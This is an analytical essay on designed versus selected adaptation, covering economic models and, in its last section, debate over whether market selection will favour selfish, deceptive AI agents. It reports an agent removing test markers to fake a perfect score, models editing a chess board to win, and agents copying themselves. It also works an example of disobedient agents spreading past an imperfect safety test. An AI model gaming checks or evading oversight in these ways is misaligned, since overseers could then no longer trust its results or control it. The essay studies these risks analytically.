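| Mechanism | How the old lineage changes | Generations until regret falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
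| Darwinian | It doesn't change | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, and successors inherit the result | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It first tries a variant that closes between 0% and 50% of the gap, then learns as above | 6.2 |

The figures are averages over 200,000 simulated histories, but simple calculations come close to all of them. Under the Darwinian mechanism, the adapted lineage grows about 8% relative to the other each generation, so it needs about 114 generations to go from one shop in 10,000 to half the population, and another 27 to reach 90%. Most of the 145 generations therefore pass before the adapted lineage is common enough to matter, a delay that Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. Under the Lamarckian mechanism, the old lineage can adapt without this delay. If it closes 10% of the remaining gap each generation, it closes 90% of the original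 gap in 22 generations.

Under the agent-directed mechanism, a lineage can create several variants of itself each generation, and an evaluator keeps the one closest to the best mix. But the figure of 6.2 generations is for a single variant, so the evaluator has nothing to choose between. The improvement from 22 generations to 6.2 comes entirely from assuming directed variation, in which every variant moves towards the best mix by a random amount. A Lamarckian lineage that closed 34% of the gap each generation, instead of 10%, would adapt at the same long-run rate. If variants were as likely to move away from the best mix as towards it, a single variant would on average leave the lineage's mix unchanged, and search could help only by choosing among several.

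Each additional variant helps less. Five variants reduce the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, and ten reduce it to 3.9. Since no variant can close more than half the gap, even an unlimited number would not quite double the long-run rate achieved with one variant. If a single variant can reach the best mix, the gain from *n* variants is proportional to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, which grows without limit, but slowly.

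How many variants an agent should create depends on whether it wants speed or low cost. If it cares only about speed and can test variants in parallel, it should create as many as it can. Lo and Zhao give the example of the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran at once in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. An agent that wants to minimize cost should create fewer variants on harder problems, because each one achieves less. For example, if a round of learning costs one unit and each variant costs 0.05, the total cost is lowest with five variants when each can close up to half the gap, and with three when each can close at most a fifth.

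### How learning weakens selection

Under the Lamarckian mechanism, redesign accounts for nearly all of the change. Selection still favours the adapted lineage, but its advantage disappears as the old lineage learns. In the first generation, learning moves the old lineage's mix by 0.02, while selection moves the population's average by only about three millionths, because so few shops belong to the adapted lineage. By the time the old lineage has caught up, the adapted one has typically grown from 0.010% of the population to only about 0.015%.

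Learning that is too slow can delay adaptation. Lo and Zhao report that the population takes 223 generations to reach 1% of its initial regret if the old lineage closes only 1% of the gap each generation, compared with 145 generations if there is no learning. Slow learning improves the old lineage enough that the adapted lineage typically remains well under 1% of the population and never replaces it.

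Lo and Zhao prove that the Lamarckian mechanism is faster in the long run if learning closes more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap, where Δ is the adapted lineage's initial growth advantage. When Δ is 0.081, this threshold is 7.8%. Learning closes 10% of the gap in their main example, only slightly above the threshold, but the Lamarckian mechanism is much faster there because learning also avoids the seed penalty.

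A selection argument can therefore fail even when firms or agents learn to do exactly what the market rewards. The population would end up with the new best mix, as the argument predicts, but the lineage that had this mix first would not take over.

### When the evaluator has the wrong target

So far the agent's evaluator has rewarded the same behaviour as the environment. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose the best mix is 0.60, but the evaluator scores variants higher the closer they are to 0.50, and learning also moves the agent towards 0.50. The agent then converges on 0.50. Its score from the evaluator improves as quickly as before, and creating more variants only gets it to the wrong target sooner.

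In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One agent was tested for hallucinated tool use, which means reporting the use of tools it never ran. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect the problem.

Selection isn't misled in this way, because the weather, not the evaluator, determines which shops survive. The adapted lineage stays at 0.60 and gains on the misdirected one by *R* each generation, where *R* is now the growth regret of the evaluator's target. The population's own regret depends on the square of its remaining error, so in the long run that regret shrinks at a rate of 2*R*. How quickly selection corrects the population depends heavily on how wrong the target is.

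| Evaluator's target | Regret at the target (*R*) | Long-run rate of correction (2*R*) | Generations for the adapted lineage to grow from one in 10,000 to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.020 | 0.040 | About 460 |
| 0.58 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | About 11,000 |

These figures follow from Lo and Zhao's formulas. A target of 0.58 is so close to the best one that selection between them is very weak. The error is also small in any one generation, since an agent that has moved from 0.40 to 0.58 has removed about 99% of its original regret, but it lasts much longer. With either target, the adapted lineage starts as one ten-thousandth of the population and eventually makes up almost all of it. The population therefore ends up about one ten-thousandth as large as it would have been if everyone had used the best mix from the beginning. This loss is the same for both targets but builds up far more slowly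 with a target of 0.58.

For a long time, the evaluator's target is a better predictor of the agents' behavior than the environment's. An economist who knew only what the market rewards would predict 0.60. If the evaluator's target were 0.58, that prediction would be off by only 0.02, but most of the population would still be at 0.58 after thousands of generations. If the target were 0.50, the error would be larger at first, but selection would correct it within several hundred generations.

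A generation here is one round of reproduction or improvement, which might take hours for software and years for a chain of shops. Even the faster correction could take centuries for the shops.

### The assumptions behind these results

Selection can correct the evaluator's mistake only if an adapted lineage already exists when the environment changes and never alters its behaviour. In effect, Lo and Zhao assume perfect persistence for the lineage that selection has to spread. If every company used the same faulty evaluator, selection could not correct the mistake, because the adapted agents would soon move to the wrong target along with the rest.

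The comparison between mechanisms also depends on how rare the adapted lineage is. If it started at 1% of the population instead of 0.01%, the Darwinian mechanism would need roughly 84 generations instead of about 141 by the same simple calculation, while the Lamarckian figure would hardly change. Alchian's argument leaves open how common adapted variants are.

Lo and Zhao exclude mutation, though they note that it could introduce the missing behaviour. That would give a population with no adapted members some chance of adapting by selection. But mutation would also keep moving some members of an adapted lineage away from the best mix, much as firms that toss a coin each January keep returning to the worse staffing rule. The model therefore doesn't show how selection compares with learning in a population that keeps producing blind variants.

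The model also has no strategic interaction. Every shop that stocks umbrellas in a wet season has *m* successors, however many other shops stock them. In a real market the price of umbrellas would fall if most shops had them, and a shop might do better by selling whatever its rivals had neglected. The best mix would depend on what other shops stocked, and a chain that changed its mix could change which mix was best for everyone else.

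## Competitive games in which designed and blind change lead to different outcomes

In a market with few firms, the best choice for one depends on what the others do, and a designer can anticipate how rivals will respond. Foresight might therefore change which outcome the market reaches, not only how quickly it gets there. Suppose two firms sell the same product. If they make *Q* units between them, each unit sells for £(18 − *Q*) and costs £6 to make.

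If each firm maximizes its own profit and takes its rival's output as given, both make 4 units. The price is £10 and each firm earns £16. Neither could earn more by changing its output alone. A firm that made 5 units, for example, would earn £15. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed such markets in 1838.

### Owners who want aggressive managers

An owner who understands this market can do better by hiring a manager who does not maximize profit. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, analysed a two-stage game. Owners first choose how to pay their managers. The managers, who know each other's incentives, then choose how much to produce. Each manager's pay rises with a weighted mix of profit and sales revenue, so a manager rewarded partly for revenue gives costs less weight. If profit and revenue are weighted equally, he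 treats a unit that costs £6 to make as though it cost £3.

Suppose only one owner does this, and the other firm's manager maximizes profit. The best weight on profit is then one half. The aggressive manager makes 6 units, his rival cuts back from 4 to 3, and the firms earn £18 and £9. The first firm gains only because its rival cuts back. If the rival had stayed at 4 units, making 6 would have earned the first firm only £12.

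But the other owner can do the same. When each owner chooses the best weight given the other's choice, both weights are 0.6, and the managers act as though a unit cost £3.60. Each firm makes 4.8 units, the price falls to £8.40, and each firm earns £11.52, less than it would earn if both managers maximized profit. The table gives a firm's profit for each combination of managers.

| | Rival's manager maximizes profit | Rival's manager has a weight of 0.6 |
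|---|---|---|
| Own manager maximizes profit | £16.00 | £10.24 |
| Own manager has a weight of 0.6 | £17.92 | £11.52 |

Hiring an aggressive manager earns an owner more whatever the rival does, so an owner who foresees the outcome still can't avoid it alone. John Vickers had made a similar argument in 1985, with managers who care about output instead of revenue. This type of argument is called strategic delegation.

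The direction of the effect depends on how firms compete. When firms sell different products and compete on price, the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model want managers who keep prices high, because a rival will respond by raising its own. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they compete on quantity and more like a cartel when they compete on price.

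The effect also depends on how well owners can foresee conditions. Suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be £3 or £9, independently of the other's, and the owners have to write the contracts before they know which. Under Fershtman and Judd's formula, the weight on profit then rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Owners who don't know their costs can't choose the right amount of aggression for them, so they stay closer to plain profit maximization.

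### Blind selection among dispositions

The indirect evolutionary approach can be used to study whether selection produces the same aggression when nobody designs it. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari used it in 1992 to explain reciprocal behaviour. In this approach, people or firms choose their actions rationally, but their dispositions evolve. A disposition spreads if the actions it leads to are profitable.

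For this market, let *b* be an imaginary bonus that a firm attaches to each unit it sells, on top of its real profit. A manager who treats a £6 cost as £3.60 has a *b* of 2.4. If a firm with bonus *b* meets a firm with bonus *b*′, and each can see the other's disposition, the first firm's real profit is

(12 − *b* − *b*′)(12 + 2*b* − *b*′)/9.

Suppose a large population of firms meets in random pairs. If every firm has a bonus of zero, each earns £16. A new firm with a bonus of 1 would earn about £17.11, so its disposition would spread. If every firm has a bonus of 4, each earns about £7.11, and a new firm with a bonus of 2 would earn £8. Selection therefore raises the bonus when it is low and lowers it when it is high, until it settles at 2.4, where each firm makes 4.8 units and earns £11.52. This bonus is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare new type can earn more than the existing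 firms.

Dufwenberg and Güth (1997), in *Indirect Evolution Versus Strategic Delegation*, derived this result for a very similar market. As production costs approach zero, their model differs from this one only in its units, and its evolved output converts to 4.8.

Blind selection and far-sighted owners reach the same outcome because both depend on the same formula. An owner chooses the *b* that earns the most against his rival's *b*′, and a new type spreads if its *b* earns more against the common type than the common type earns against itself. When *b* is 2.4, no other value earns more against it, so no owner wants to change and no new type can spread. Foresight here affects only the speed, since an owner can choose 2.4 at once, while new types take time to appear and multiply in a population.

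The agreement is less surprising because only the firms' dispositions vary blindly in this model. The firms still work out their best outputs and know what their rivals want. *Conjectural variations and evolutionary stability* (Müller and Normann, 2002) studies a related model in which selection acts on each firm's beliefs about how its rival will react. Only correct beliefs were stable, so selection can also produce something that looks like foresight.

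Dufwenberg and Güth concluded that design and evolution lead to different results. In their version of delegation, the owner pays his manager a fixed amount per unit, and the manager bears the cost of production. The manager's pay does not depend on the price, so he has no reason to cut back when a rival expands, and the owners end up at the Cournot outcome. Fershtman and Judd had noticed the same result for contracts that order a manager to make a certain quantity.

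This difference seems to come from the kind of contract, not from its being designed. If each firm in the evolving population made a fixed quantity regardless of its rivals, selection would also lead to 4 units, because a firm that made 5 would earn £15 while the others earned £16. A fair comparison between design and selection has to give both the same dispositions to work with.

### When rivals cannot see a firm's disposition

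Aggression raises a firm's profit only if rivals know about it. Suppose every firm has a bonus of 2.4, but no firm can see another's disposition. If one firm secretly maximizes profit, its rival still makes 4.8 units. The profit maximizer makes 3.6 units and earns £12.96, compared with £11.52 for the other firms, so its disposition spreads. In a population of profit maximizers, a secretly aggressive firm gains nothing, because its rivals go on making 4 units. Dufwenberg and Güth point out that evolution and delegation both lead to the Cournot outcome when dispositions are private.

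Like the secret profit maximizer, an owner is tempted to let his rival think that his manager cares about revenue while privately telling the manager to maximize profit. Fershtman and Judd reply that firms seldom change their managers' contracts, so in repeated dealings managers would learn what their rivals really want. Their model has only one round, so they assume this learning rather than derive it. Their reply also depends on contracts lasting, since a contract that an owner could rewrite at any time would not deter rivals.

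### Selection against a single rival

In the cases so far, a disposition spread if it earned more than others in a large population. The result changes if a firm only has to beat the one rival it trades against. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) uses such a case against Friedman's claim that survival favours firms that maximize profit. If firms have market power, one of them may give up some of its own profit in a way that costs its competitors even more, which Schaffer called "spiteful" behaviour.

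In the example, each firm starts at 4 units and earns £16. If one of them moves to 5 units, the price falls to £9. That firm now earns £15, which is less than before but more than its rival's £12, so it is more likely to be the one that survives.

The lead of the first firm over the second is

(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)(*q*₁ − *q*₂),

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their outputs. For the first firm, this is greatest when *q*₁ is 6, whatever the rival makes. When both firms make 6 units, the price equals the cost and neither earns anything. Even then, a firm that cut its output to 5 would fall behind, since it would earn £5 and its rival £6.

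Spite helps a firm spread only if the firms it harms make up a large enough share of those it is compared with. The two firms could be one pair among many, each pair in its own town, with a firm spreading if it earns more than the average of all the others. A firm that moves from 4 units to 5 then earns £15 and its rival earns £12, while firms in other towns still earn £16. With four firms in total, the other three average £14.67, so the spiteful firm is ahead. With six firms, the other five average £15.20, so it is behind. In a large population, harming one rival barely lowers the average, which is why the indirect evolutionary approach led to 4.8 units and not 6.

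If all the firms sell in the same town, however, adding more of them does not protect the profit maximizers. They all receive the same price, so whichever firm makes the most units earns the most, as long as the price is above cost. But with a hundred firms, profit maximization alone would bring the price down to about £6.12, and spite could lower it by only another 12p. Schaffer's objection to Friedman is therefore much weaker in trades with many small firms than in trades with a few large ones. Delegation also matters less when there are many firms. With a hundred, the best bonus in this market falls from £2.40 to about 12p, and Fershtman and Judd proved that managers' incentives approach plain profit maximization as the number of firms grows.

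| What a disposition has to do | Can rivals see it? | Units per firm | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn the most for an owner | Yes | 4.8 | £11.52 |
| Earn more than a large population | Yes | 4.8 | £11.52 |
| Either of these | No | 4 | £16 |
| Earn more than the only rival | No | 6 | £0 |

None of the differences in the table comes from foresight. An owner who wanted above all to out-earn his rival, perhaps because a bank would refinance only the stronger firm, would also deliberately choose 6 units. So anyone predicting what these firms will do needs to know what success depends on and what rivals can see before asking whether the firms plan ahead.

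Foresight can do more when a game has several stable outcomes. In one case that Fershtman and Judd describe, 4 units and 4.8 units would both be equilibria if demand were certain and owners could also order their managers to make a fixed quantity. Fershtman and Judd argue that the owners would realize they both earn more at 4 units and settle there. Blind selection involves no such comparison, because firms in an industry that makes 4.8 units compete with one another, not with the firms that would exist if everyone made 4.

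### How rare deviations choose between conventions

Economists have studied this problem most closely in models of conventions. The following example uses payoffs from *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996). Ten firms each choose between two technical standards, A and B, and every firm deals with the other nine. The table shows what a firm earns from each partner.

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
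|---|---|---|
| Firm uses A | 8 | 0 |
| Firm uses B | 4 | 6 |

In each round, every firm picks the standard that would have paid best against the others' choices in the previous round. If all ten firms use the same standard, whether A or B, they keep using it. They all earn more when everyone uses A than when everyone uses B, but a firm that uses A gets nothing from a partner that uses B. A firm using A therefore does better by switching once four of the other nine use B.

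Suppose firms occasionally deviate from their best choice. If four firms move from A to B at once, the whole trade ends up on B two rounds later. To return to A, seven firms have to deviate at once. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and Peyton Young, in an article the same year, showed how such deviations can determine which convention lasts. They assumed that a firm has the same small chance ε of deviating in every situation. The chance that the trade leaves A in a given round is then roughly proportional to ε⁴, compared with ε⁷ for leaving B.

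When ε is 1%, four or more of the ten firms deviate in the same round about once in 500,000 rounds, and seven or more about once in 860 billion. The trade therefore spends almost all its time on B, although everyone would earn more under A. As ε approaches zero, the share of time spent on B approaches 100%.

Bergin and Lipman asked what happens if the rate of deviation depends on the situation. Suppose firms deviate at rate ε when B prevails but only at rate ε² when A does. Leaving A still takes four deviations, but their joint probability is now proportional to ε⁸, which is smaller than the ε⁷ for leaving B. With ε at 1%, firms leave A about once in 48 trillion rounds, so they spend about 55 times as long on A as on B. In this example, A wins whenever the rate of deviation from it is ε raised to a power above 7/4. For very large populations, the threshold is 3/2.

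They then proved, much more generally, that for any long-run outcome possible without deviations, there are small rates of deviation, varying with the situation, that bring long-run behaviour as close to that outcome as one likes. The precise predictions of the earlier models therefore come from the assumption that all the rates shrink together, not from the deviations themselves.

Bergin and Lipman also gave a reason why firms might deviate less from A. If deviations are experiments, a firm that already earns the highest possible payoff has little reason to try anything else, while firms stuck on B might experiment in the hope of reaching A. This requires very little foresight, because firms only have to know that something better exists and don't need a plan for getting everyone to adopt it. Yet it is enough to make A the winning convention instead of B.

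### Are costly mistakes rarer?

Van Damme and Weibull (2000) replied in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* that Bergin and Lipman had not shown that realistic deviations vary in the way their argument requires. They treated deviations as mistakes. In their model, a player can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, but care takes effort, and eliminating mistakes completely would take too much. A player takes more care when a mistake would reduce their payoff more.

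For one of the cost functions they use, the chance of a mistake comes to

δ/(δ + *l*),

where *l* is the loss from a mistake and δ measures how burdensome care is. In the example with ten firms, a firm that wrongly leaves A loses 4 per partner, since it gets 4 instead of 8. A firm that wrongly leaves B loses 6, since it gets nothing instead of 6. If δ is 0.04, mistakes happen about 0.99% of the time under A and 0.66% under B. So B takes more deviations to upset, and the deviations are also rarer.

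As δ approaches zero, both rates fall in proportion to it, and mistakes under A remain about one and a half times as common as mistakes under B. When all the rates are very small, this fixed ratio can't overcome the difference between four deviations and seven. Van Damme and Weibull proved that the original predictions survive under fairly mild conditions on the cost of care. In an example they constructed that violates these conditions, the long-run outcome need not be unique, but the outcome that the earlier models predict is still possible.

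The two sides disagree about what people pay attention to when they deviate. Bergin and Lipman's experimenters consider how well they are doing, which is 8 under A and 6 under B, so they should deviate less from A. Van Damme and Weibull's players consider how much they would lose, which is 4 under A and 6 under B, so they should deviate less from B. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, likewise argues that Van Damme and Weibull's result comes from players' attention to losses and not from the effort of avoiding mistakes. Van Damme and Weibull's reply is therefore convincing for accidental mistakes but does not cover deliberate experiments.

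Both theorems also concern what happens as deviations become vanishingly rare. For a real trade, the actual deviation rates matter more than how fast they would shrink. If ε is 1%, a deviation rate of ε² under A makes deviations a hundred times rarer there, and the trade will spend more time on A whether or not that ratio would change at smaller values of ε.

### Deviations that people make on purpose

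*Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) changes what people deviate to rather than how often they deviate. Two groups, such as workers and employers, have to agree on one of three contracts, which pay workers and employers respectively 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. A worker and an employer who ask for different contracts both get nothing. In the model, intentional deviators ask only for contracts that would pay them more if enough others did the same.

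Blind mistakes most easily upset a contract when the people who benefit from it give it up by accident. If the first contract prevails, then once 12% of employers offer the third by mistake, workers do better on average by asking for 36 than by asking for 5, and the convention collapses. Naidu and colleagues find this an implausible account of how customary crop shares or collective bargaining change, since employers rarely make such offers by accident.

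When deviations are intentional, three quarters of the workers must demand the second contract before employers do better by agreeing to it. The table gives the smallest share of one group that must deviate to upset each contract when the groups are the same size.

| Contract (workers, employers) | Blind mistakes | Intentional deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 60 | 12% | 75% |
| 12, 20 | 25% | 71% |
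| 36, 1 | 2% | 75% |

Blind mistakes therefore select the middle contract, which gives each side a third of the most it could get. Intentional deviations select the first contract. The first and third contracts are equally hard to upset, but when the middle contract breaks down, the first usually replaces it, because imposing the first takes 71% of employers, while imposing the third would take 95% of workers. In general, when the groups are of equal size, intentional deviations lead to the contract with the highest product of the two payoffs, here 5 × 60 = 300.

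Intentional deviations can therefore select a different outcome from blind ones, but not necessarily a better one. In this example, they select a contract that pays employers twelve times as much as workers, while blind deviations select a moderate one. But in a related game, where both sides get what they ask for as long as their demands are compatible, blind and intentional deviations select the same division.

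Intentional deviations also help the smaller group, because a few people are more likely to deviate together by chance than many are. If each worker holds out 10% of the time, at least three out of four will do so in about one round in 270, but at least 30 out of 40 will practically never do so. These workers have an aim but hardly any foresight, since they do not coordinate a strike or wait for a moment when it might succeed. A union that did either would need a different model.

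### Experiments on how people deviate

Laboratory experiments can show which assumptions about deviations from the best reply are realistic. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had a large population play a coordination game in which two groups preferred different conventions. The subjects mostly chose the best reply to what others had just done. How often they deviated depended on the payoff from the best reply, but not on the payoff from the deviation. The deviation rate also differed between the groups and declined as the game went on.

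These results are evidence against a single, constant rate of deviation. The rate depended on the payoff from the best reply, not the payoff from deviating, which favours Bergin and Lipman's idea that people consider how well they are doing. The difference between the groups fits intentional deviation, although a group might deviate more for reasons other than trying to bring about the convention it prefers.

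In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) studied people who had to coordinate with others in a network, and found that 96% of decisions were best replies to the current situation. Deviations were less frequent when they cost more, as Van Damme and Weibull assumed. Deviations also varied with the payoffs subjects had received, in ways that suggested trial and error, and some people deviated more than others. There was little sign that deviations clustered.

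The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Raising the best reply's payoff while holding the deviation's payoff fixed also raises the loss from deviating, so people who respond only to the best reply's payoff can appear to respond to losses. Comparing standards A and B separates the two explanations, because A has the higher payoff and B the larger loss. A gains an advantage if people deviate less when they are doing well, whereas B gains one if they deviate less when they have more to lose.

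The 96% figure also gives an idea of how long these processes might take. If each of the ten firms deviated 4% of the time, independently of the others and whichever standard prevailed, the trade would leave A about once in 2,300 rounds and B about once in 57 million. If the firms reviewed their standards every month, the trade would take nearly 200 years on average to leave A. Over shorter periods, the best prediction is usually that the trade will keep its current standard.

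Differences between firms can make change slower still. Suppose four of the ten firms each deviate 10% of the time and the other six never do. The average rate is still 4%, but all four have to deviate together to upset A, which happens once in 10,000 rounds, and they can't upset B at all. Change also becomes less likely if deviations decline over time. If every firm starts at 4% and the rate halves every 100 rounds, the chance that a trade on A ever leaves it is only about 5%. Whichever standard the firms adopted first would then probably last, even if a single manager of all ten would have quickly switched them to the other.

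## Whether AI agents are bred by engineers or selected by markets

Engineers decide how to train an AI agent, and their company decides whether to release it. Customers then decide whether to use it, and if too few do, the company may close. Each of these decisions affects which agents people keep and copy. If the engineers usually determine which agents those are, their aims are a good guide to what future agents will be like, but if customers do, a selection argument about the market is a better guide.

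Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will matter more than the engineers' aims. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI agents will differ, because companies will adapt them to different tasks and put different limits on what they may do.
2. Developers will keep and copy features of existing agents when they build new ones.
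3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Competition between companies and between states will do most of the selecting, because anyone who turns down the most effective agents will lose to rivals who use them.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits, and the conditions under which it favours altruism probably won't hold between advanced AIs and humans.
6. So the most influential agents will probably be selfish.

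By "selfish" he means traits such as deceiving people, seeking power and resisting shutdown. The first three steps are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which are easy to satisfy. Kettles, for example, satisfy them because they differ, manufacturers copy the good ones, and some outsell others. The argument therefore depends on the fourth and fifth steps.

To illustrate the fifth, Hendrycks compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second has every option the first has and more, so he expects it to do better in general. This follows if customers treat the two agents alike, but a company liable for its agent's actions may pay more for one it knows will never break the law. Similarly, owners in Fershtman and Judd's model gain from hiring managers whose aims rivals can see. Whether selection favours the second agent therefore depends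 partly on what customers can find out about it.

### Hendrycks's answer to the objection from design

Hendrycks himself raises the objection that humans build AIs and so may seem able to shape them however they want. He answers with two stories.

In the optimistic story, a careful laboratory called OpenMind discovers an algorithm for building human-level AI. It sells the algorithm at a reasonable price, which discourages others from developing their own, so its researchers' intentions shape nearly every agent in the world. In the other story, many companies adapt agents to their own purposes, and the less responsible ones set weaker limits. As the agents prove reliable, companies check them less and give them vaguer goals, and eventually agents design other agents.

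If markets select AI agents, selfish agents can spread even if no engineer wants them. Designers choose each agent's initial traits, and competition then determines which designs people copy. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic agents, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

Alchian could have made the same reply to Penrose about a trade's average workforce. The reply does not depend on blind variation, so pointing out that engineers design agents on purpose isn't enough to refute it.

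Selection does require traits to persist, and Hendrycks's argument is weak on this point. He expects AIs to modify their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour, which would produce millions of generations in a human lifetime. But a modification is not a round of selection. A customer who reviews her suppliers once a year selects once a year, however often their agents change in between. If an agent rewrites a trait before the market has rewarded it, selection cannot spread that trait.

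### Domestication and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they deny that AIs will therefore become selfish. They argue that the conditions are only a minimal definition, and that evolution can meet them while differing greatly from the kind that produced wild animals.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space is a way to describe how evolving populations differ. It resembles a graph with several axes, each measuring one feature of a population. The axes include how faithfully offspring copy their parents, how smoothly success changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than accident. Populations with plenty of variation, accurate copying and a fairly smooth relation between traits and success are paradigm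 cases of Darwinian evolution. Marginal cases include empires, which grow and shrink but don't clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses, which reproduce but don't mutate.

Boudry and Friederich consider AI development some distance from a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution. Developers borrow improvements from one another, whereas in paradigm cases offspring inherit only from their parents. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch instead of changing it a little at a time. Most importantly, people direct the process with foresight. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more people do this, the less Darwinian the process is.

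They compare AI development to domestication, in which a breeder chooses which variants reproduce to suit the breeder's own aims. Only the fittest dogs had puppies, but fitness depended on pleasing people, so dogs became docile. Boudry (2025) presents the same contrast to a wider audience in *The Selfish Machine*, where the first question about any intelligent machine is whether it evolved by natural selection.

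The framework helps describe how AI development differs from evolution in the wild, but we can't infer which traits will spread from how far a process is from the paradigm. Borrowing weakens selection between developers, because a developer gains little from an improvement that its rivals copy within a month, but the improvement still spreads. Foresight makes variation more directed, but toward whatever the designer wants or the market pays for, just as people have bred dogs to fight as well as to fetch. So the analogy with breeding supports predicting docile agents only if the people who control reproduction want docility and can recognise it.

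Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. They think that if superintelligent AIs "go feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, selection could favour dominance and the ability to avoid shutdown, which would put human societies in grave danger.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels find the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. In April 2026 they published an article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about evolvable AI, meaning AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Its abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, where humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises from an open environment.

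The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains their main objection. Farmers chose animals for traits that did not affect human control over their reproduction, whereas developers choose AIs for cognitive ability, which could help an AI deceive people and escape human control.

They also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for the ability to escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that docile agents always pass a developer's safety test, while disobedient agents fail it 90% of the time but spread one and a half times as fast once released. If the developer tests every generation, the ratio of disobedient to docile agents is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 each time, and the disobedient ones soon disappear.

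Now suppose that for every 10,000 docile agents there is also one that disobeys in a way the test catches only 10% of the time. The ratio of these agents to docile ones grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 per generation, so after about 31 generations they are equally common. The test has removed the disobedient agents it detects reliably, while those it usually misses have spread. But the developer also has those 31 generations to notice this and improve the test, so the outcome depends on whether the test or the agents change faster.

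Boudry answered in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette. In a version on his own site, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he denies that greater cognitive ability brings a desire to escape. For decades, developers have selected chess computers for playing strength, and the programs are no harder to control than before. This is good evidence that skill alone doesn't produce disobedience, but a chess program can only choose chess moves, while general-purpose models have more options. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, cite an experiment in which reasoning models that could not beat a chess engine sometimes edited the board.

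Müller and his co-authors also objected that many users and competitors select AIs, particularly when developers publish a model's weights and anyone can copy and modify them. Boudry replies that selection by many people can still be breeding, since thousands of people with different tastes produced the varieties of dogs and crops. He adds that such diversity makes it less likely that all AIs will evolve toward one selfish type.

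Differences in what companies want can pull agents in different directions, but companies may also share some preferences. A thousand companies may want agents for a thousand different jobs, but most will want the job finished quickly. If agents that ignore restrictions finish sooner, that shared preference can shift the whole population toward ignoring restrictions, while the other preferences largely cancel out.

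In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) wrote in *Reply to Boudry* that developers will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Boudry answered in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always worked this way, choosing dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

The analogy with breeding is fair, but it leaves out the difference in scale. A breeder who overlooks a rare fault in a dog has one dangerous dog, whereas a fault in an agent is present in every copy. An agent that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 test tasks without a failure. If customers then give its copies a million tasks a day, they will fail about ten times a day.

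Boudry also denies that current models deceive anyone in the biological sense, because a deployed model's propagation does not depend on whether its deception succeeds. This seems too hasty. If a developer keeps the versions that score well on a test, a version that passes by deception has more successors, as with the agent that removed the markers for hallucinated tool use. This can happen even if the agent has no interest in having successors. Boudry's stronger point is that developers retrain models when they discover such behaviour, so detected deception usually makes a model less likely to have successors.

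The two sides disagree less about policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, though he expects any arms race with feral AIs to resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues think that danger is closer, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't easily use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

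### Methodical and unconscious selection

Many of the breeders who shaped dogs and crops had no plan for the species. Charles Darwin called this unconscious selection in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). A man who keeps pointers tries to get good dogs and breeds from the best of them, without wishing or expecting to change the breed. In methodical selection, a breeder has a definite goal, such as a new strain of sheep. Darwin thought unconscious selection was powerful. He described how two owners bred sheep purely from the same Leicester stock for more than fifty years and ended up with flocks that looked like different varieties.

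Domestication includes both methodical and unintentional selection, but a breeder's aims are a guide to the result only when selection is methodical. AI development can include both kinds too. A company that rejects every version that disobeys a test instruction selects methodically for obedience. The same company may base its next agent on whichever current one customers use most, because it wants a good product. If customers prefer agents that finish jobs without asking permission, the company also unintentionally selects against obedience.

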